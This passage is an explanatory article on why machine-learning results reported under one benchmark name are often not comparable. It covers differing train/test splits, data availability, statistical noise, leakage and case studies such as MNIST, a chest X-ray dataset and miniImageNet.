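# Benchmark splits and data availability: why machine-learning results under one benchmark name are often not comparable

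## What a benchmark score depends on

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public test that research groups use to measure and rank their models. Papers report the result as a single number, and readers compare these numbers as if they had all been measured under the same conditions.

Results reported under the same benchmark name are often not comparable. One name can cover several versions of a dataset, or one dataset that different teams have split differently into training and test sets. A two-point gap between two papers may then come mostly from differences in the data, not the models. Whether two results can be compared depends largely on the split and on data availability, meaning whether another team can obtain the exact items an experiment used.

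### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset divided into a training and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. Its learning problem is to name the digit in a small grey image. Each item in the dataset pairs an image with its label, the correct digit. The common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number, in this case the percentage of test images the model gets wrong.

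The leaderboard is the ranked list of results. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept one on his personal website, and *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning data, reprints it as it stood in February 1999. A linear classifier, one of the simplest methods, misclassified 12.0% of the test images. A boosted version of LeNet-4, an early neural network, misclassified 0.7%. Here the linear classifier is a baseline, an older or simpler method whose score a new method has to beat.

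Training adjusts a model until its answers on the training items match their labels. A program that memorised all 60,000 training images would score perfectly on them but be useless on new handwritten digits. Researchers therefore score models on items not used in training, and treat the result as an estimate of the expected error, which is the average error on new items from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the models, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Leakage, where information about test items reaches the model through its training data or through preprocessing, violates the first condition.

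Training does not determine choices such as the number of layers or how long to train, so teams usually try many variants and keep the best. Suppose a team tries a hundred variants that each have a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on 1,000 test images. If the variants err independently, the highest score will be somewhere near 92% by chance. If the team picks its variant by test score and reports that same score, it overstates the variant's accuracy by about two percentage points. With a separate validation set, the team can choose a variant without using the test set, which it keeps for the final measurement. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that already warned of "training on the testing data".

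### The score as a function

A published score therefore has more inputs than the model whose name stands next to it:

$$\text{score}(A, D, p, s, m) = m(f, D_{\text{test}}), \qquad f = A(D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{val}})$$

Here *D* is the release, one dated or numbered version of the dataset. Preprocessing *p* is whatever the team does to the items before splitting them, such as cleaning, filtering or rescaling. The split *s* divides the processed items into training, validation and test parts. The learning method *A* produces a fitted model *f* from the training and validation parts, and the metric *m* scores *f* on the test part. For accuracy, *m* is the number of right answers divided by the number of test items.

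LeCun's old MNIST leaderboard shows how much preprocessing can affect a score. It has two rows for k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. The method's error rate was 5.0% on the original images and 2.4% after slanted digits were straightened. Anyone who compared the 5.0% baseline with a new method running on straightened digits would credit the new method with up to 2.6 points of improvement that came from the straightening. The leaderboard labelled its rows, so a careful reader could avoid this mistake. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, make the general point that a score is a property of a model and a protocol together.

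An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that large language models train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model saw before the test.

### A split is a list of labels

Mancino and colleagues, who survey research on recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), write the split as a function that gives each item exactly one label:

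$$s: \{1, \dots, n\} \longrightarrow \{\text{training}, \text{validation}, \text{test}, \text{excluded}\}$$

Two splits are the same when they give every item the same label, such as training or test. Splits of equal size can still differ. An official split is one that the dataset's makers publish, either as a list of items or as a rule that always gives the same list. An author-defined split is one that a paper creates for its own use. It becomes an inherited split when later papers copy it from that paper or its code.

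Most papers describe their split in words, most commonly as proportions such as "80/10/10". For example, a log might contain twenty film ratings numbered by date, with 1 to 15 from Ann and 16 to 20 from Ben. Each of the following teams can truthfully write that it split this log 80/10/10 chronologically.

| What the team does | Training | Validation | Test | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the whole log | 1–16 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | none |
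| Cuts each person's ratings, rounding down | 1–12, 16–19 | 13 | 14, 15, 20 | none |
| Cuts each person's ratings, rounding up | 1–12, 16–19 | 13, 14, 20 | 15 | none |
| Drops people with fewer than ten ratings, then cuts, rounding down | 1–12 | 13 | 14, 15 | 16–20 |

Because 90% of Ann's fifteen ratings is 13.5, a per-person split has to round. Rounding would matter little if one large log were split once, but a per-person rule rounds once for every person. The choice between splitting the whole log and splitting each person's ratings matters more. The team that splits the whole log trains on only one of Ben's ratings and tests only on Ben, while the team that rounds up tests only on Ann. Rating 15 is training data for one team and test data for the other three.

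Random splits can also make results differ. Python programmers often split data with a function from the scikit-learn library. According to its documentation page, *sklearn.model_selection.train_test_split*, the function shuffles the items by default, and the split is repeatable only if the caller passes a seed, the number that starts the random generator. In the page's example, splitting five items numbered 0 to 4 gives a test set of 1 and 4 with the seed 42, and 3 and 4 with shuffling off.

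Publishing the list of examples in each split is safer than publishing the seed, because a split depends on both the seed and how many random numbers the program has already drawn. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) describes a data builder that used one seeded random stream to choose the validation sets of several tasks. A change to one task's labels altered how many numbers the program drew, so every later task got a different split. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) re-implemented another group's split function with its published seeds, but describes the resulting splits only as "likely, but not proven, to be identical", because another step in the original code may have drawn random numbers first.

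### When two published scores are comparable

Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, define a model comparison study as an experiment to decide which of several models performs a task better, by one measure, after learning from the same experience. In terms of the function above, a difference between two scores belongs to the methods only if every other input is the same:

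- Both teams used the same release, item for item.
- Preprocessing left both with the same items and the same labels. Steps that change only what the model receives, like straightening digits, can count as part of the method, provided the paper says so.
- Every item carries the same split label in both experiments. The training list matters as well as the test list, because a method with more or easier training items has a head start.
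- Both teams computed the same metric in the same way.

Gundersen and colleagues add a condition about effort: a fair comparison gives every model the same budget for tuning and computation.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) accepts that fixed test sets let methods compete on the same examples, but argues that the real basis for comparison is the distribution those examples came from, of which any one test set is a noisy sample. On this view, two papers don't need identical splits if each averages its scores over many random splits of the same release, made by the same rule. Their averages are then comparable within the margin of noise. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to splits made by different rules. In *Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset for recognising human activity in a Ghanaian game, models working from video and models working from body poses performed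 almost identically on a fixed split, but their results diverged sharply when the test held out whole participants or pairs of players. Scores under these protocols estimate different quantities, so averaging over more splits would not make them comparable.

A team with a new method can compare it with an older one on the same split by either reusing the split on which the older method got its score or rerunning the older method on the team's own split.

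A team that reuses the split can copy the older score without running anything, but it needs the exact items and the exact list, and it inherits any errors in them. Mancino and colleagues note that an inherited split can pass on undocumented assumptions, sometimes after the rule that produced it has been lost. A copied score also depends on its original preprocessing and metric code, which the new team may not have matched. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) found that, in 22 of 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable parameters, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. The comparison models were rerun under one setup for only 8 of the 40.

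Rerunning the older method lets a team control every input, but it requires computing power and the older code. Without the code, the team must rebuild the method from its description, which *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls labour-intensive. Türkoğlu acknowledges that sometimes the older model cannot be run at all, and copying its reported score is the only option.

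Researchers who rerun an old method to compare it with their own want the new one to win, and they tend to tune the old one less. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for it. I would not attribute all of these gaps to poor tuning. Where neither paper reported a spread, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. The leaderboard can also merge results from different evaluation protocols, because judging whether two results are compatible is "non-trivial even for humans", so some of the apparently weak baselines may be sound scores on another split.

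Even so, rerunning models tends to produce a more durable finding, which is how they rank against each other. The Max Planck Institute essay reports that model rankings largely carry over from one image dataset to another, while absolute scores do not. *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering* (2018), which describes an earlier experiment on Amazon product reviews, found a similar pattern within one dataset. Scores varied considerably across five random splits, but the order of the models stayed consistent.

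### Reproducing a result and comparing two results

Reproduction concerns one result, and its definition varies. Gundersen and colleagues call an experiment reproducible if people outside the original team, using the documentation that team shared, reach the same conclusion, even if the exact numbers differ. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, define reproducibility more narrowly, as redoing the experiment with the same data and analytical tools, and call work replicable when it holds up on different data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team obtained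 the results with the same experimental setup.

Whether a result can be reproduced is separate from whether it can be compared with another result. If a paper releases its code, its data and the full list of examples in its own split, anyone can rerun it and get the same 91%. But if its table sets that 91% beside an 89% copied from a paper with another split, the comparison doesn't show which method is better, even if others reproduce the 91%. Conversely, two teams can train on the official training set and send their predictions to an evaluation server, which holds the secret test labels and does the scoring. Their scores are comparable even if neither team releases any code and nobody can reproduce either result.

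### Split drift and data availability

Split drift occurs when scores published under one benchmark name come to be based on different splits. It can happen even when every team is careful. For example, a dataset may be released without an official split, so the first team to use it makes its own. Another team cannot find that split and makes a new one using what looks like the same rule. Later papers use one or the other, depending on whose code they started from, and soon a results table contains scores from both.

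Mancino and colleagues classified the splits used in 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset, drawn from 517 papers in recommender research. In 57% of the pairings, the paper used some kind of random split. A random split comes out different each time, so other researchers can reuse it only if somebody publishes it. Fixed or inherited splits accounted for 8.4% of the pairings, and in 3.7% the paper did not declare its split.

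Researchers can fix these problems only as far as the data is available. The definition requires the exact items because even a good description of them is not enough. *Datasets* describes how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new sets, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field.

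According to the ACM policy quoted in sysartifacts' *Badges*, "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have placed artifacts they created in a public archive, with a link and an identifier. Under that wording, a paper could earn the badge for its code even if no one can get the dataset, which someone else made. A later team could then run the code on other data, but it could not reuse the original split or check that the method still gets its original score.

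## How a different split changes the score

Training and testing the same method on two different splits of the same release will usually give different scores. Some of the gap is chance, because one test set may happen to contain easier items than the other. Some may come from leakage, if a split puts closely related items in both the training and test sets. The official test set may also differ in kind from the training data. A new random split mixes the two, which removes a difficulty that the official split contains.

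### Chance

Suppose a trained model would answer a fraction *p* of all possible items correctly, and its test set holds *n* items drawn at random. The number of right answers then behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The measured accuracy has a standard error, meaning its typical distance from *p*, of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 1,000 random test items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would give a score between 77.5% and 82.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

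Now suppose a model B scores 82%, with a standard error of 1.21 points. How much B's two-point lead means depends on whether the two models answered the same items. If each team used its own test set of 1,000 items, the two errors are independent and their variances add:

$$z = \frac{0.82 - 0.80}{\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}}} \approx 1.14$$

Here *z* is the gap measured in standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this wide about 25% of the time. Researchers usually look for a *z* of about 2, which equally good models would reach only 5% of the time.

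If both models answered the same 1,000 items, their answers can be compared item by item:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

McNemar's test uses only the 100 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would favour either one with equal probability, so B would win about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. B won 60:

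$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0$$

The scores are the same as before, but the evidence is stronger because both models were tested on the same items. Unusually hard items lower both scores, and that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With separate test sets, A may simply have been given the harder one. In this example, using the same items cuts the variance of the difference to about a third. Teams with separate test sets would need roughly 3,100 items each to reach a *z* of 2.0.

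McNemar's test requires each model's answer to each item, but papers often publish only totals. If two models get 800 and 820 of the same 1,000 items right, the number of items that only one of them got right could be anywhere from 20 to 380, so *z* could be anywhere from 4.5 down to 1.0. A team that copies an older score from the same split therefore can't run the test unless the older team released its predictions.

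The formula assumes that a model's errors are independent. Correlated errors widen the spread. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the formula came reasonably close to the spread found by repeatedly resampling the data on three classification tasks.

### Measured variation across splits

The standard error describes one trained model. A new split also changes the training items, so the method produces a different model. Training involves random choices too, such as the starting values of a network's parameters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 training runs. Across five deep-learning tasks, drawing different data produced the most variance. Many papers vary only the starting values, which generally produced less than half as much.

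The total variance was about as large as a typical published improvement. In simulations from the same work, training each method once and comparing the two scores gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements.

The networks in those experiments are small by today's standards, but many test sets are still small. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that more than half of the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 items. If a team keeps 20% of such a dataset for testing, it has fewer than 200 test items, and a model's score of 80% has a standard error of at least 2.8 percentage points.

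*Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering*, presented in 2015, tested a new method on Amazon product reviews. In the Arts category, the method had a mean squared error of 1.413 (lower is better), while an older method called HFT had 1.425 when rerun on the same split. HFT's original paper had reported 1.388 on a different split, and comparing against that number would have made the new method look worse than HFT. The change of split moved HFT's score by 0.037, about three times the gap between the two methods on the same split.

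The models still kept their order across that experiment's five random splits largely because of the pairing effect, since an easy test set raises every model's score. But the order is stable only if the models' scores differ by more than the noise that remains after pairing.

In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), the best method's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% over five splits. The methods' scores tended to rise and fall together, but no method was best on every split. The leading methods' average scores differed by about as much as scores varied from split to split.

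In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) found a much less stable ranking on E-DAIC, a set of recorded interviews for detecting depression. Its official split has 163 people for training, 56 for validation and 56 for testing, so classifying one more test person correctly raises accuracy by 1.8 points. Ishikawa and Duke built 96 model configurations and ranked them twice, once on the official test set and once by five-fold cross-validation on the other 219 people. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test, and the official winner came forty-first in cross-validation. When Ishikawa and Duke resampled the 56 test people, the official winner stayed in first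 place only 32.3% of the time. Scores on the official split are comparable with each other, but ranking first on it is weak evidence that a method is better.

Averaging over more datasets reduces some of the noise from the choice of split. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares models for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) on up to 60 splits per dataset. Using only one split per dataset barely changed the overall ranking, but rankings on individual datasets became much less stable, and on several datasets win rates changed by more than 20%. So one split per dataset may be enough to tell which model is better in general, but not which is better on a particular dataset.

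Language-model tests usually have no training split, but the choice of test items still matters. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) gives all models the same 899 questions and puts the smallest gap it can resolve at roughly two points. If two models with accuracies near 80% answered separate sets of 899 questions, their scores would have to differ by about 3.7 points for the test to resolve the gap.

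Eve and colleagues recommend splitting repeatedly and averaging. The variance of an average over *K* random splits is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. More splits shrink the first term. The second remains, because all the splits reuse the same finite dataset. By an older approximation, τ is the test fraction times σ², so with 20% of the data for testing, most of the benefit should arrive within five splits. In the experiments of Eve and colleagues on tissue scans and text, the benefit kept growing. At best, 20 splits gave an estimate as steady as a single test set about 11 times larger would.

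The same overlap makes the usual error bars too narrow. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, computed 95% confidence intervals from five-fold cross-validation in the usual way, which treats the folds as independent. Across roughly 1,800 datasets, the intervals contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time.

Changing the validation part can change a ranking even if the test part stays fixed, because teams use the validation part to choose each method's settings. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, reran part of TabZilla, a benchmark of 36 tabular datasets. Simple neural networks had an average rank of 10.79 in the original results. With more thorough tuning and one validation part, they reached 6.09. When five-fold cross-validation was used to choose the settings, they reached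 2.1, ahead of all 18 original models. Some of that last gain probably comes from averaging the predictions of the five fold models, not only from choosing better settings. On one dataset, a single validation part made the neural network look worse than XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, although the two could perform about equally. On another, it wrongly made XGBoost look worse.

### Leakage through the split

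A different split can raise or lower a score by chance, but leakage usually raises it. A random split is safe if the items are unrelated, but many datasets contain several items from the same patient, speaker, document or time period.

Suppose each patient in a large dataset has five X-ray images, and a team assigns each image at random, 80% to training and 20% to test. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So about 99.8% of test images come from a patient who also has images in the training set. If a patient's images all carry the same diagnosis, a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

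Interviews have the same problem. If a team splits them by question or by speaking turn, a model can memorise how a participant talks. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies of depression detection in which at least six had the same people in training and test. Another sixteen described their splits too poorly for the reviewers to tell. Assigning all of a patient's or speaker's data to the same split avoids this overlap.

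Training and test data are harder to separate when time is involved, as Weytjens and De Weerdt show for predictive process monitoring in *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention*. Researchers in this field use logs of business processes, such as loan applications, to predict how much longer each running case will take. Each case yields several items, one for each stage it has reached.

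Suppose a loan application opens on 28 September and closes on 12 October, and a team puts everything before 1 October in training. The item for 28 September goes into training with the answer "14 days left", and the item for 6 October goes into the test with the answer "6 days left". The case is split across both sets, and its closing date can be worked out from the training answer. Assigning whole cases to a set by start date keeps each case together, but the training set still contains a closing date that nobody could have known on 1 October.

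Weytjens and De Weerdt propose keeping only training cases that closed before the cut-off date. This can remove a lot of data. After this step and several others, 84,233 cases from a log of 251,465 purchase orders remained for training, and almost none remained from two logs of travel declarations. They also found influential papers on this prediction task that used a 67/33 split by date, an 80/20 split by date and five-fold cross-validation, so the papers' scores were not comparable even on the same logs.

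In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran pairs of experiments on eight small tabular datasets, with each pair differing only in one leak. Copying 20% of the test items into the training set raised AUC by 0.0152 on average. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained 0.0255, while logistic regression, a simple linear method, gained 0.0065. Roth found the same pattern on about 2,000 datasets: the better a method could memorise individual items, the more it gained from duplicates. A leaky split can therefore change a ranking even if every team uses the same one.

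Roth also compared random splits with splits by date. Random splits raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets with real change over time, and by almost nothing on the rest. Only 14 datasets had verified timestamps, so the average is rough.

Including the test items when rescaling the columns is a leak, but it barely changed the scores in either study. Both used tabular data, however, and neither measured the effect of having images or recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to images and text.

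An official split can leak too. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues, cites a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, had duplicates in its training set. Without the duplicates, model performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. Published test items can also end up in a language model's training text, a form of leakage called contamination.

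The most cited count of affected research is from Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which reports leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024.

The total doesn't show how common errors are, because the list is made up of reviews that found them. It also covers more than bad splits. In a review of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, 53 had errors, which included having no separate test set. Related items in both the training and test sets, listed as non-independence, affected 42 of 59 papers in a molecular biology review and 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review.

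Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, but the advantage nearly vanished after they corrected the leaks. One leak came from using the training and test data together to fill in missing values. Sharma found this practice harmless in a test that removed values at random and filled the gaps with column medians, so the result may not extend to more elaborate methods or to data whose gaps follow a pattern.

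### A test set of a different kind

A test set can also contain different kinds of items from the training pool. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing only how test questions were sampled moved a language model's accuracy by 3.39 points on average in English and 4.95 in Korean. *Time to Split* (2025) reports that the ranking of recommender models regularly changed with the splitting rule.

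A clear recent example is the dataset of children's chest X-rays, labeled "normal" or "pneumonia", that Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. Its official split has 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) removed exact duplicates, drew a larger validation set from the training pool while keeping each patient's images together, and left the test set otherwise unchanged.

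They then tested whether the official test set resembles the training pool. They used an existing neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers to predict which set each image came from. If the two sets were random samples from the same collection of images, the classifier would do no better than guessing, with an AUC near 0.5.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | AUC |
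|---|---|
| Training pool and official test set | 0.697 |
| The same, normal images only | 0.898 |
| The same, pneumonia images only | 0.664 |
| The same two parts with shuffled labels | 0.503 |
| The team's own training and validation parts | 0.542 |

The last two rows are controls. With shuffled labels, the classifier performed at chance, as expected. It could barely separate the team's own two parts, which come from the same pool. Leakage doesn't explain the difference either, since no test image had a near-copy in the training pool at the team's main similarity threshold. The cause remains unknown, because the release doesn't document how its makers acquired and selected the images.

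Vangala and colleagues also trained a classifier only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. In cross-validation inside the training pool, it told pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. On the official test set it scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing. Evidently, the files for the two diagnoses were processed differently in the training pool, and that difference did not carry over to the test set.

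Some teams combine all the images and make a new random split. About 89% of the images come from the original training pool, so most images in any new test set would carry the same file signature as the training images. A model that had learned the signature instead of the disease would keep its high score. The shift between the training and test sets would also disappear, because both would be random samples of the same images.

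The official split also exposes another problem. The team chose each model's decision threshold, the score above which it reports pneumonia, on validation images from the training pool. These thresholds gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787 on the official test set. The best possible threshold for each model, which nobody could choose without the test labels, would have given an average of 0.870.

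Published results on this dataset come from both kinds of split. One paper pooled and re-split the images and reported an accuracy of 0.937, and another reported 0.988 from cross-validation on the pooled images. Vangala and colleagues tested a modern image model on the official split and got 0.858, 13 points below the higher of those scores. The studies also differ in model and training, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the split. Vangala and colleagues did not train their image models on a pooled split, and they note that the file experiment doesn't prove that any image model uses the shortcut.

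Their other measurements suggest that the choice of split could easily affect the score more than the choice of model. Under one fixed protocol, eight pretrained networks differed by only 0.026 in AUC on the official test set, and most of the pairwise differences were within the noise for a test set of 618 images.

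## Datasets released without a split

Teams that pooled the chest X-rays and divided them again ignored an official split, but many datasets never had one. Their makers released labelled items without dividing them, so every team had to decide which items to train on and which to test on.

### The early record

Some of the oldest benchmarks did have a split. TIMIT is a collection of recorded American English, about five hours long, in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each. *Datasets* traces it to a 1986 speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The programme's manager, Charles Wayne, graded progress by performance on shared data. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved release in October 1990, and TIMIT was already divided into training and test parts, which later became standard. A funder comparing several groups has to give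 them all the same test, so TIMIT needed a split.

David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, started the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1987, when he put online a collection of datasets for experiments. Pat Langley recalls that other researchers adopted it quickly, partly because they could compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks.

Researchers often could not fairly compare results on datasets released without a split. Prechelt's *Proben1* (1994) examined the two public archives available to neural-network researchers, UCI's and a much smaller one at Carnegie Mellon University. With a few exceptions, the archives did not specify which items were for training and which for testing, and none of their datasets had a validation set.

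"Glass", one of the UCI problems that Prechelt used, has 214 examples. If two teams each draw a random quarter for testing, each gets about 54 examples, and on average the two test sets share about 14. The other 40 examples in one team's test set are in the other team's training or validation data. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 6.2 percentage points on 54 examples, so two equally good methods could easily score six points apart.

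Researchers at the time also tested on very few problems. Prechelt (1995), in *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking*, reports on 113 journal articles that presented a learning algorithm. About a third used no realistic problem, and 41% used exactly one. He writes that even when two articles used the same dataset, their results were usually not comparable, because researchers encoded the data differently, divided it differently, or did not specify the division.

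### Proben1's rules

Proben1 was Prechelt's attempt to fix this. It consists of 15 learning problems, nearly all from the UCI archive, and a set of rules for running and reporting experiments on them. Its central rule on splits requires papers to specify exactly which examples they used for training, validation and testing, not just how many. As an extreme case, Prechelt describes a two-class problem in which all the training examples happen to belong to one class. He calls imprecise descriptions of the split "probably the most frequent (and the worst) obstacle" to comparing published results on neural networks.

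Each Proben1 file lists its examples in a fixed order. The first 50% are for training, the next 25% for validation and the last 25% for testing. Every file also states the exact number of examples in each part, because the percentages don't always give whole numbers (a quarter of 214 is 53.5).

Proben1 has three versions of each problem, which differ only in the order of the examples, to show how much results depend on the split. If a paper follows the Proben1 conventions, the name "glass1" is enough to identify its split. The files "glass2" and "glass3" give two more splits of the same examples, and Prechelt asks authors to report a result for each split separately. A letter after the name changes which blocks of the file are used for training, validation and testing. In "glass1d", for instance, the first quarter is for validation, the next quarter for testing and the last half for training.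 Prechelt recommends these lettered splits only when three splits are too few, because they are not independent of each other.

This solved the problem for papers that used Proben1, but other groups kept making their own splits of the same archive. *Partitions and Source Code*, a web page from the University of Córdoba in Spain, provides one group's splits of datasets, mostly from UCI, so that others can compare their methods with the group's published results. Each split puts 75% of the data in the training set and 25% in the test set, with the same class proportions in both.

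A team that uses Proben1 without a validation set also trains on 75% and tests on 25%. Two papers could take the same UCI dataset from these two collections and both correctly report a 75/25 split, while testing on different examples. Their preprocessing would also differ, because the Córdoba group filled in every missing value with the column's average or most common value, while Proben1 sometimes gives the network an extra input that marks the value as missing.

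### miniImageNet

The name of a later image benchmark, miniImageNet, came to cover several splits even though the team that created it eventually published its own. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the benchmark in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) to test whether a model can learn a new category from a handful of examples. They took 600 images from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels. The dataset was small enough to fit in a computer's memory, which made it convenient for quick experiments.

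Here Vinyals and colleagues split the data by class, with 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. Each test task picks five of the 20 unseen classes and gives the model one labelled image of each, or five of each in the easier version. The model then sorts new images into the five classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The conference version of Vinyals and colleagues' paper gives these numbers, but its description of the dataset does not list the classes. A later revision, dated December 2017, has an appendix with the classes in each part and a link to a file that names the exact images. By then, Ravi and Larochelle (2017) had published a second split in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, and other researchers adopted it.

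Ravi and Larochelle's version probably has different classes too. *Pytorch implementation of Optimization as a Model for Few-shot Learning*, a GitHub reimplementation of their method, has users download the images already sorted into training, validation and test folders. Each class has its own folder, named with its ImageNet code, and the three codes in the page's example are not in the class list that Vinyals and colleagues published. Two teams reporting results on miniImageNet may therefore have used different images as well as different splits.

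The kinds of classes also differ. Vinyals and colleagues chose their 100 classes at random but used the first 80 on the list for training and the last 20 for testing. The list follows the order of ImageNet's codes, which put animals first, so just over half of the training classes are animals, such as dogs, snakes and birds, and none of the test classes are. The test classes include trombone, tennis ball, pretzel and pineapple. In the other version, the only validation class shown on the GitHub page is an animal, the goose.

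The same paper has evidence that the choice of test classes can matter a great deal. Vinyals and colleagues also ran experiments on full-size ImageNet in which they held out 118 classes, chosen at random in one experiment and made up of every breed of dog in the other. They compared their method, Matching Networks, with a simpler one that used the features of Inception, a strong image classifier, to find the most similar labelled example.

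| Classes held out for testing | Inception features | Matching Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 118 random classes | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| 118 dog breeds | 59.8% | 58.8% |

Changing the held-out classes lowered both scores by about 30 points, and the new method went from 5.6 points ahead to one point behind. Telling dog breeds apart is an unusually hard test, so scores on two ordinary selections of 20 classes should differ by much less. But published gains on miniImageNet are only a few points, so a much smaller effect could account for them.

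*Alignment Based Matching Networks for One-Shot Classification and Open-Set Recognition* (2019) compares scores from the two versions. It uses Ravi and Larochelle's classes and reports that its method improves on Matching Networks from 42.4% to 51.3% with one labelled image per class, and from 58.0% to 63.0% with five. But 42.4% and 58.0% are the scores Vinyals and colleagues had published for their own split, so Matching Networks had trained on 80 classes and the new method on 64, and their test classes differed.

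This could have favoured either method. Training on more classes should have helped the older method, which would make the true improvement larger than the paper reports. But if the new test classes were easier, the true improvement is smaller. Rerunning Matching Networks on the new split would show which method was favoured.

The comparison also depends on which version of Matching Networks a paper copies the score from. Vinyals and colleagues reported four versions, with or without adjusting the model to each task's labelled images (fine-tuning) and with or without representing each image in the context of the others (full context embeddings). On their own split, with one labelled image per class, the four scored 41.2%, 42.4%, 44.2% and 46.6%. Copying the 46.6% instead of the 42.4% would have raised the baseline by 4.2 points on the same split.

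Some later papers wrongly describe Ravi and Larochelle's split as 64 training, 12 validation and 24 test classes, instead of 64, 16 and 20. Both versions add up to 100, so the error is easy to miss. Teams that download the sorted folders still get the correct split, but a team that builds the dataset from the wrong description ends up with four extra test classes, and so with a third split.

Few-shot object detection, in which a model has to both find and name new objects in a photograph, had a similar problem. Researchers used two incompatible splits and mixed results from both in the same tables. The split determines which classes are new and which few labelled examples the model learns each one from. With only one example per class, replacing a clear photograph with a cluttered one can plausibly change the score.

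A dataset can also lack a usable split even if its makers published one. The makers of COCO, a collection of photographs with captions, kept the test captions secret, and many teams re-split the public part for their own experiments.

### Seven ways to split one viewing history

Researchers have measured this variety most thoroughly in recommender systems. Mancino and colleagues surveyed 1,497 paper-dataset pairs and sorted them into seven families of splitting protocol. Suppose Clara watched films 1 to 10, one a month from January to October. The table shows how each protocol could treat her history, using 70/10/20 where a protocol needs proportions.

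| Protocol | Share of pairings | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
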